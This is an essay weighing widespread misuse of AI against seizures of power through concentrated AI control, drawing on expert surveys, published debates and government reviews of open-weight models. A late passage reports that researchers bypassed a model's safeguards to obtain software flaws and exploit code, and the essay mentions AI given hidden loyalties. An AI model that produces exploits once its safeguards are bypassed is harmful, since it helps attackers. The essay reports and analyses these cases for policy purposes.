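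A question about smaller disasters has the same limitation. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They thought of deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, about as often as transport accidents.

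The cybercrime forecast bears most directly on diffuse misuse. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. In the forecast, annual losses by 2031 are $24 billion higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. At Righetti's value per death, that difference is equivalent to about 2,700 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 that his model adds for lone biological attackers. Including unreported losses and losses outside the United States would increase the cybercrime figure, perhaps by a lot.

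The question closest to concentrated abuse was about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040, but gave about a 25% chance in the rapid scenario that at least two of the other eight would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

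If the eight countries had equal and independent risks, each would need a 12% chance of turning authoritarian by 2040 to produce that 25%. The chance of three or more turning authoritarian would then be about 6%, close to what the panel said. A 12% chance over the period is about 0.9% a year, which is roughly two and a half times the rate implied by Davidson's guess for the United States and about equal to the rate at which democracies have partly eroded since 1995. The company's threshold is also much higher than partial erosion. In 2024, for example, it still rated Turkey a "hybrid regime" instead of an authoritarian one.

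This forecast is very pessimistic, but it is not an estimate of AI-enabled coups. It includes democracies that fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and it does not distinguish between a regime that might lose power at the next crisis and one that might never fall. However, the experts who gave high numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

The panel also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute did not report how such a restriction would change the forecasts for cybercrime or democracy, which would have been the most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to restrict access.

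The next wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. The forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A restriction that delayed medical progress would therefore cause harm that is not counted under either danger.

### How many actors will have leading AI?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed people about how many actors would be able to build leading AI models in 2035, but not about the harm those actors might do. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses given between April 30 and June 2026, mostly by people who work on foreign policy. Respondents placed a slider on a scale from two or three actors to dozens. The half nearer two or three drew 46% of respondents,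 and the half nearer dozens drew 54%. Only 10% were near the middle.

In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps disagree about how the technology will develop. One expects better AI to keep needing more data and computing power, which few can afford. The other expects a breakthrough that makes leading models smaller and cheaper.

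An analyst who averaged these views would describe a world that hardly anyone expects and get the risk wrong. With a 1% yearly chance that each controller attempts a takeover and a 20% chance that any given rival stops it, the earlier formula for a few controllers gives a yearly risk of 1.9% for three controllers and 0.05% for thirty. Weighting these results by 46% and 54% gives 0.9%, but putting the average number of controllers, about 18, into the formula gives only 0.4%.

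Brandt and Segal also asked what would change people's forecasts. More than 60% said a serious accident affecting national security or public safety would concentrate AI in fewer hands, and 43% said the same of a binding international treaty. These answers support the concern that a disaster caused by misuse would concentrate control further. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, and respondents' main worries included democratic backsliding and companies gaining control of their regulators.

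The sample came from the Council's members and partner institutes. About 84% of respondents were based in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Concentration was expected by 61% of people aged 35 to 49 but only 32% of the oldest group. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall share expecting concentration only slightly, to about 49%.

### Why the panels differ by orders of magnitude

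The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI of any kind by the same year at between 0.08% and 1%, which is 20 to 260 times lower.

Different definitions could explain most of this gap. A LEAP catastrophe has to kill about 800 times as many people as a Delphi one. If deaths followed the power law that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, with α = 0.62, an event 800 times as large would be about 63 times rarer. Dividing 21% by 63 gives 0.33%, which is within LEAP's range. The calculation is crude, because many of the Delphi catastrophes would be financial, but it shows that the two panels need not disagree much about the underlying danger. Saeri and colleagues similarly point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for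 2030.

Other differences are harder to explain this way. LEAP's question about smaller disasters used the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study, set a far lower threshold for deaths and included any AI cause, so its probability should be higher. But LEAP's experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was only a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. A quarter of their 62% probability for 2050 is about 16% by 2031, which is less than the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone.

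One possible reason is that LEAP asked about a single event, while some Delphi participants added up losses over the five years. One of them treated $100 billion as $20 billion a year and argued that cyberattacks involving AI had already passed that rate. Anyone who agreed would have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, and a few such answers can raise an average a lot.

The choice of average also matters, because the Delphi figures are means and the LEAP figures are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Experts on both panels disagreed widely. The Delphi experts differed most over how many points to give to catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

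People who divide 100 points among five levels may also tend to leave a few at each one. Even with mitigations, the Delphi experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including toxic content and AI that performs worse for some groups of people. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them in this way, because the risks are probably correlated. Still, experts who gave toxic content a 5% chance of catastrophe were probably not distinguishing carefully between small probabilities, yet a 0.03% chance of lock-in was enough to reverse the ranking of the two dangers.

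### Who answers, and how accurate they are

People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours on a survey about its risks. Of the 826 people whom the Delphi researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, acknowledges the same problem and separates academics, industry staff and safety researchers to reduce it.

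If this kind of selection inflates the estimates of both dangers by the same factor, it matters less for comparing them than for judging either one. But the factors may differ, because someone who volunteers out of fear of engineered plagues may not be unusually worried about coups, and partly different groups of people rated the two risks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in a review of such surveys that a question's wording, and any number it mentions, can also shift the answers. The review finds some advantage in panels like LEAP, which survey the same people repeatedly and can show whose forecasts improve with new evidence.

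Past accuracy gives only limited guidance on whom to believe. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity in a tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and equal accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show which group is right about the extreme ones.

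Researchers cannot easily correct the answers either. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists adjusted forecasts beside its experts' original ones in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Such an adjustment needs a record of similar questions with known answers, and there is no such record for authoritarian lock-in or engineered pandemics.

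Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but overestimated it on a programming test, where the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The Delphi study closed in November 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos model made AI-assisted hacking a much more immediate concern, so a repeat might well give weapons and cyberattacks a clearer lead.

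LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress may also understate how much risk rapid progress adds compared with a world where AI advances very little. The forum essay *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the slow scenario already assumes more progress than many forecasters expect, for example in household robots.

AI systems may soon make such questions much easier to ask. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is not yet clear whether they can also handle conditional questions, such as how a restriction on open-weight models would change the risk of a coup. Researchers could ask them thousands of these questions in an afternoon, but would have few outcomes to check the answers against.

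## Researchers who argue for one ranking or the other

Some writers argue that one of the two dangers is worse, without estimating how likely or how large either is. They disagree mainly about whether defenders could keep up with attackers who have similar AI, and about how rulers would treat everyone else if nobody could challenge them.

### Cheap weapons and a few people willing to use them

People who consider widespread misuse the greater danger often cite Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and Bostrom regards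 that as luck.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people.

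Some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Righetti's model of lone attackers uses a similarly speculative rate of 0.03 attempts per million people per year. If everyone had the means, that would be about 240 attempts a year. Even a rate a hundred times lower would give more than two a year, so the argument depends little on the exact number of willing people and much more on whether a weapon that accessible could devastate civilisation in a single attack.

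Bostrom also argues that halving the number of people willing to attack might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose a million people are willing and able to attack, and the number needed is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from one to a million. Cutting the attackers to 500,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million, and the probability of that is about 5%. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people with access to a dangerous AI model would barely reduce the chance of devastation, though it would halve the expected number of attacks.

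Since partial measures would not be enough, Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person per year, or roughly 1% of the world's income. It might have to be in place before the weapon existed, because someone could publish instructions within days of a discovery.

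Bostrom accepts that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government taken over by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Even a system built but kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a crisis, and that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

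However, he says very little about how large that risk is, gives no overall verdict, and treats the hypothesis as an open question. Anyone who uses his paper to rank misuse above concentrated abuse has to add an assumption about how dangerous the remedy is. Suppose again that a death takes away 50 years of life and that a year lived under oppression loses a tenth of its value. A century of tyranny over eight billion people would then be as bad as 1.6 billion deaths. A surveillance system that removed a 10% chance of 1.2 billion deaths would be worthwhile if it added less than a 7.5% chance of that tyranny. If the tyranny would last a thousand years, the limit falls to 0.75%.

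The economist Robin Hanson writes in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking and so on, as many people in technology say they are. He also warns that extreme, unlikely cases can be a bad basis for policy. His demand for data is reasonable, but a flat trend would be weak evidence against a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, because one could appear suddenly.

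### How would unchallenged rulers treat people?

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* accepts a monopoly and considers how bad life under it would be. Its author, who works on limiting the spread of offensive AI capabilities, expects the United States and China to take over their leading AI projects and then stop anyone else from building comparable systems. The author thinks this is necessary because some weapons will be offence-dominant, meaning attack is far cheaper than defence. Mutual deterrence works between two nuclear powers but breaks down as the number of armed actors grows.

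The author then argues that most people would probably be fine even if a handful of leaders held all the power. Advanced AI would produce so much wealth that rulers could give everyone an excellent life for a tiny share of it, so only a few of them would need to care slightly about other people. More selfish rulers couldn't force the generous ones to stop, for the same reason that the United States can't impose its wishes on nuclear-armed North Korea.

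This argument requires several rulers, each with their own weapons. If each has a 50% chance of caring enough, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten does, compared with 50% for a sole ruler. The same reasoning applies to cruelty. If each ruler has a 5% chance of wanting to torment people, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten does, and the others could not safely stop that ruler either.

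A commenter on the post rejects the assumption about motives, arguing that people also have an urge to dominate others, which in many people is much stronger than their altruism. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and they will keep it only while they can threaten the powerful. Being economically useful is not enough, since a slave in a diamond mine is useful too. North Korea's rulers can deter foreign armies, but their subjects have no way to deter the rulers. The commenter concludes that cheap offence-dominant weapons are good because they let small groups harm powerful states but not defeat them.

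The reply is persuasive about motives but much less so about weapons. A weapon protects ordinary people only if it threatens rulers in particular, and a plague might kill millions of strangers before it reached a well-guarded leader. Firearms also helped small colonial forces dominate people who had fewer of them. Even if AI takes away people's power to strike or refuse orders, deadlier weapons would not necessarily replace that power.

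Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated the same question in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). They exchanged and revised drafts about ten times over a month but still disagreed. Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. He argues that secure power would make most rulers kinder, although the struggle for power has usually made them worse.

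Herd reasons that no past ruler has been truly secure. Monarchs who lost power risked death or torture, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. In one example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that future production collapsed. Herd thinks incompetence and greed have caused most of the suffering under dictatorships, and that an honest superintelligence would remove the incompetence and abundance would remove the greed. Rummel, who came to count Mao's famine as democide, would have attributed much more of that suffering to intent.

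Herd predicts a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person controls a superintelligence, and a 1% to 10% chance of a horrible one. He admits that he is very uncertain and that sociopaths are overrepresented among the powerful. He gives no comparable probability for a world where many people control such systems, so readers can't check his ranking against his own numbers.

cousin_it replies that the same ruler can treat different people very differently, depending on how much power he has over them. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrific to the Congolese. Herd's answer is that a ruler with superintelligent machines, unlike Leopold, would not need anyone's labour. But the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either, cousin_it points out, and it treated them terribly. Herd attributes that to greed for land, which he expects abundance to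 remove. cousin_it also doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser, since rulers tend to want AI that doesn't second-guess them. If several rulers compete, those who spend the least on their subjects will probably win.

A commenter raised a further problem for Herd's claim that rulers would improve over time. A ruler might eventually choose to become wiser, but might first make some strange choice that ends all further reflection. Let ε be the yearly chance that the ruler makes a good change permanent, and δ the yearly chance of making a bad one permanent. If both are small and constant, the chance of a good final outcome is about

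ε / (ε + δ)

If ε is 1% and δ is 3%, the chance is 25%, however long the ruler lives. So even if rulers are secure and live long, Herd still has to show that they are much more likely to settle on good changes than on bad ones.

Herd argues for concentration only for AI that could threaten humanity's existence, which narrows the disagreement. He would prefer to distribute less dangerous systems widely, even some that could help people make biological weapons. His preference for concentration also depends partly on the danger of AI turning against human intentions, not just on misuse. Without that danger, he says, he would be undecided between concentration and wide access. Both writers would prefer that nobody build obedient superintelligence.

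Shlegeris also considers concentrated abuse the more worrying danger, but his argument is mainly about neglect. He fears that developers will spend too much on technical measures against terrorists and too little on preventing seizures of power. He could be right even if terrorists were the larger danger, since additional money may do more good where few people have worked.

### Can defence spread as quickly as attack?

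cousin_it's case for giving many people their own AI depends on defence improving alongside attack. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI may design a cure in another basement. Police drones could shoot down assassins' drones, and an intelligence agency's AI could stop a hacker. Large-scale terrorism would then remain out of reach for small groups, while their AI would still help them support themselves and resist the powerful on a small scale.

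Several of these defences depend on a strong state, so a world that relied on them would not give everyone equal power. The historical evidence is also only partly relevant. cousin_it notes that British India had repeated famines that killed millions, and that these ended with independence. But independence gave Indians control over their government, not individual access to dangerous weapons. This history is therefore better evidence for putting a few powerful AI systems under democratic control than for giving everyone their own.

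The offence-dominance post objects that defenders have to succeed against every type of weapon, while attackers need only one that works. If there are 20 types of weapon and defenders have an independent 95% chance of being able to stop each one, they have only a 36% chance of being able to stop them all. An attacker could also release two pandemics at once to overwhelm hospitals that had prepared for one. This is a serious objection, but the chance of stopping every type would be much higher if the same measures, such as cleaner indoor air, worked against many weapons.

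*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society will need better defences whether or not it restricts AI, because restrictions become less feasible as costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

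Some researchers divide defensive measures by whether they take effect before, during or after an attack. To discourage terrorists from using AI to attack power stations or water supplies, governments can agree to prosecute attackers across borders. Operators can use AI to block attacks, and can keep spare equipment and repair plans to limit the damage. Most of these measures don't give anyone control over other people's AI, although closer monitoring could.

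Bernardi and colleagues present this as an addition to restrictions and do not rank the dangers. Bostrom likewise favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He warns that this approach only delays the danger if destruction has a lasting advantage over defence. Defence-first policies are therefore most attractive to people who are unsure which danger is larger, but they don't settle what to do about a weapon that nobody can yet stop.

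*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) takes another middle position. Konwinski accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with those companies, rather than openness at all costs. More groups would then control advanced AI, but not everyone would have access, so the effort's safety would depend on whom it admitted.

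### One Western project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought consider whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or close all but one. They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They accept that the spread of world-ending technologies, or a takeover by AI, might cause more expected harm than concentrated power, but they currently doubt it.

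A single project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It could also keep its best systems to itself, since it wouldn't have to sell them to stay ahead. It would probably work more closely with the government, too. Rules might solve these problems, for instance by limiting the project to training and safety testing while private companies competed to sell access. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore such rules, and Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that reliably prevented this.

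The effect of a single project on diffuse misuse depends largely on how likely the model is to be stolen. In the forum discussion *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one critic supposed that hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they had a 33% chance against each of three projects, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%. The reply was that a single project might be a larger and more tempting target. If the government merged three laboratories with 100 employees each and expanded the combined project to 1,000 employees, spies would have more people to recruit.

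The same critic argued that each extra project adds another chance of building a dangerous AI, and that one failure could be catastrophic. Davidson answered that one responsible project could also help all the others by showing how to make AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence of danger. He thought this benefit outweighed the added risk at the time, but conceded that this could change once AI could design world-ending weapons. His preference for several projects therefore also depends on the balance between attack and defence.

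Davidson later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and two probably better than six. The risk of a takeover alone can't easily explain both preferences. In the earlier formula for a few controllers, two are safer than one only if each has more than a 50% chance of stopping the other, and in that case six are safer still. His preference for two over six must come from other dangers that grow with the number of projects, such as theft or reckless racing. He said other conversations had made him more worried about racing.

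### The assumptions and how to test them

| Position | Attack and defence | Rulers' motives | Number of actors | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | A cheap weapon may be impossible to stop without intense policing | Mostly left open | Thousands of willing attackers | A bad world government might never end |
| Monopoly on offence-dominant weapons | Attack wins for at least one weapon | At least a few rulers care slightly about others | Two governments or a handful of leaders | The monopoly lasts, but life under it is good |
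| Reply about the power to threaten | Small groups can harm states but not defeat them | The urge to dominate is often stronger than altruism | Many people who can threaten rulers | Oppression lasts while people cannot threaten rulers |
| Secure power improves rulers | Attack eventually wins if many people have superintelligence | Most people become kinder when secure | One ruler or a small group | Long rule gives time to improve |
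| AI owned by many people | Defence improves along with attack | Rulers treat people worse as their power over them grows | Many owners and a strong state | Powerless subjects have no way out |
| Several Western projects | Theft matters more if attack is easier than defence | Some leaders might attempt a coup | A few projects, perhaps two | A coup could lead to permanent dictatorship |
| Defence first | Preparation can reduce the harm from a given capability | Not a main concern | Developers multiply as costs fall | Not a main concern |

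The balance between attack and defence is the easiest of these assumptions to test, at least for existing technology. Researchers could give the same AI models to teams of attackers and defenders and measure which side gains more. For software, they could also compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long most owners take to fix it. They could build Hanson's missing data series from records of attacks by small groups, adjusted for changes in reporting. These studies would not reveal much about weapons that nobody has invented yet, which matter most to Bostrom.

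Tests of rulers' motives would be less direct. If Herd is right, repression should ease when a ruler becomes more secure. Chae's finding that autocracies with stronger armies killed more civilians seems to count against this, but it comes from civil conflicts, when rulers were under threat. A better test would follow the same rulers before and after they defeated their main rivals. Researchers could also check whether cousin_it's example of Leopold is typical by comparing how other colonial governments treated people at home and abroad. Racism and economic interests would make the results hard to interpret, though. Even the most secure past ruler depended on human supporters, so neither test would settle what someone with obedient superintelligence would do.

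Hired hackers could help resolve the dispute over a single project by trying to steal models from companies of different sizes, with the companies' permission. Their success rates would replace the invented 50% and 33%, although a foreign intelligence agency would probably succeed more often.

Nobody can test in advance whether a regime would last a thousand years. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI advanced quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. Researchers can, however, measure how much AI is speeding up AI research and whether the leading project is pulling away from its rivals. Permanent control would be more plausible if the lead were large and growing, and less plausible if rivals kept catching up within months.

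## Government assessments of open-weight models

Governments have come closest to weighing the two dangers against each other when deciding whether companies may publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A company that offers a model only through its own website or API can monitor how people use it, refuse some requests and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these, because anyone can run the model privately, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

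These features also weaken a few companies' control over AI. A start-up that has downloaded a model keeps it even if the developer becomes a competitor, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone. But open weights mainly let more people provide models and direct what they do. Developing a leading model remains very expensive, so even if open models were widespread, the world might still depend on a few companies to build them.

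### The American report of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, carried out the study and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate.

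NTIA counted only marginal risks and benefits, which it defined by three conditions. The effect had to differ between open and closed models. It had to be greater than the effect of smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the effect of open models already published, because nobody can withdraw those.

Because this baseline includes the models already available, each new release can look safe while the total risk keeps rising. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. The test also reduces the measured benefits of a release, since one more open model adds little competition where many are already available.

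NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The first finding was soon outdated, as OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test nine months later. However, the Active Site trial then found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory.

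The findings on cyberattacks were also tentative. Criminals could retrain an open model on their own attack data, and NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be more convincing phishing messages. But free hacking tools were already common, and defenders could use open models to find security flaws or analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT. This shows the advantage of being able to cut users off, but also that attackers use closed models even when open ones are available.

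NTIA's most definite finding was that open models had increased the harm from sexual images of children and non-consenting adults beyond what closed models and older technology made possible. Most of the models responsible were too small for the study, which covered models with at least 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, had 860 million. Size was becoming a poor guide to ability in general, since Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat its older model with 70 billion on several tests.

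### Competition and political power

NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on top of AI models, but to change little among the companies that train the leading models. Meta planned to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. The proposed national research resource for American academics would have received $2.6 billion over six years, which is about $430 million a year, or a sixteenth of Meta's planned spending on chips for 2024.

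The agency therefore warned that open weights might create "the perception of more competition" while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. A large company can also publish a model for strategic reasons. If everyone adopts it, the company sets the standard, benefits from outsiders' unpaid improvements and makes it harder for rivals to sell their own models. But open models also lower the cost of starting a business and protect the business from a supplier that might cut off access.

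This evidence concerns market power, which is a poor measure of the danger of concentrated abuse. A monopolist in a country with working courts can overcharge its customers but can't imprison them, while ten competing companies might all sell surveillance systems to the same dictator. Market concentration still matters if it leaves one company with an AI system that nobody else can match, as in Forethought's account of a coup through exclusive access. But to judge that risk, a regulator would need to know how far ahead the company was and who could oversee it, as well as its market share.

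NTIA discussed the political side mainly in connection with foreign governments. "Countries of concern" could use American open models for target recognition, drone swarms or intelligence work, partly offsetting American restrictions on chip exports. In these cases, openness gives more power to governments that might abuse it. The agency did not assess whether an American company or president might use closed AI to seize power, so it left out much of the possible benefit of openness.

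### The choice to monitor

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. Restrictions would have made it harder for outsiders to study the models and could have pushed talent and investment to other countries. Promoting openness without monitoring would have left the government unprepared if serious risks appeared.

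The agency proposed that officials identify specific risks, set a threshold for each, prepare responses in advance, and intervene when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It illustrated this with a grid for deciding what to do if AI helps people make a weapon. One side lists who could make it, from an average person to someone with a specialised doctorate, and the other lists how easy the materials are to buy. If only people with a doctorate or master's degree could make it, from heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If an average person could make it from things in a local shop, the government might restrict open models, the materials, or the retraining of closed models.

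Of the factors in Righetti's model of lone attackers, the grid covers who could make a weapon but not how many people would try or how many would die. It also omits the harm a restriction might cause. NTIA asked officials to consider benefits as well, but gave them no common unit for comparing a plague with a loss of competition, let alone with a dictatorship. NTIA did not reach an overall conclusion on whether open models did more harm than good, because the technology was changing too fast.

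NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might produce the evidence for a restriction only after someone has published the dangerous model. It therefore proposed testing the best closed models, since open ones usually reach the same abilities later, after a delay it called the "policymaking runway". If the delay is six to nine months, as Lambert estimated, a government that needs a year to pass a rule has to start before any model has the dangerous ability. NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks.

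### From monitoring to promotion

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first major American rule on exporting model weights. It exempted open models but limited where companies could send the weights of the most powerful closed ones. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not export these weights to the most restricted countries, and in most others could store them only in highly secure data centres. A company could therefore have needed permission to store a model's weights in a foreign data centre, but not to publish them openly. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

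The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and promoted openness. It left the decision about releasing weights to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that these models let start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider and let organisations with sensitive data run models themselves, and that researchers needed access. It also expressed the hope that American open models would become the standard in other countries.

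The plan dealt with misuse separately, calling for the government to test leading models for national security risks and for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen customers. It did not estimate how much risk would remain or specify when a model would be too dangerous to publish. It treated dependence on a few AI providers as a problem for businesses and researchers, with little attention to the political power those providers might gain.

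### Europe and the international report

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models unless the models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers of ordinary open models don't have to prepare some of the technical documents that closed developers must prepare for regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

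European regulators may also consider a model's reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This partly captures the danger of depending on one model. But the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 lists four systemic risks for developers to address: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The list does not include seizure of power by the people who control the model.

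The Act's rules on how people use AI come closer to addressing the abuse of concentrated control. They ban social scoring and restrict live facial recognition by the police in public places. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it excludes some of the government uses that would matter most in a coup.

When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began its review of AI models in 2023, it looked only at economic questions and left security and online safety to other bodies. One of its principles was that there should be a lasting variety of business models, including open and closed ones. In April 2024, it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large companies, and warned that they could use their control of chips, data and distribution to protect themselves from competitors.

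Competition tests can be narrow, as the CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI shows. In March 2025, after more than a year, the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not enough control for a merger investigation. The decision settled a question about corporate ownership, and the CMA had no reason to investigate whether an executive at either company could give an AI system hidden loyalties.

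The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with the backing of more than 30 countries, treats open models mainly as a challenge for managing misuse. It says they help researchers and less wealthy users, but warns that people can remove their safeguards more easily, use them without monitoring and keep them after the developer discovers a problem. It makes no policy recommendations. The first edition, from January 2025, included a section on market concentration, which warned that one flaw in a dominant model could disrupt many industries at once. In the 2026 edition, the chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy instead.

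### The American order of June 2026

The clearest test of a government's power to recall a closed model came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

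The concern involved a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

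On this evidence, the bypass would fail NTIA's test of marginal risk. Officials may have worried more broadly that a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. That would be reasonable, because Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Most of the public detail comes from the company, which had a strong interest in showing that the order was unnecessary.

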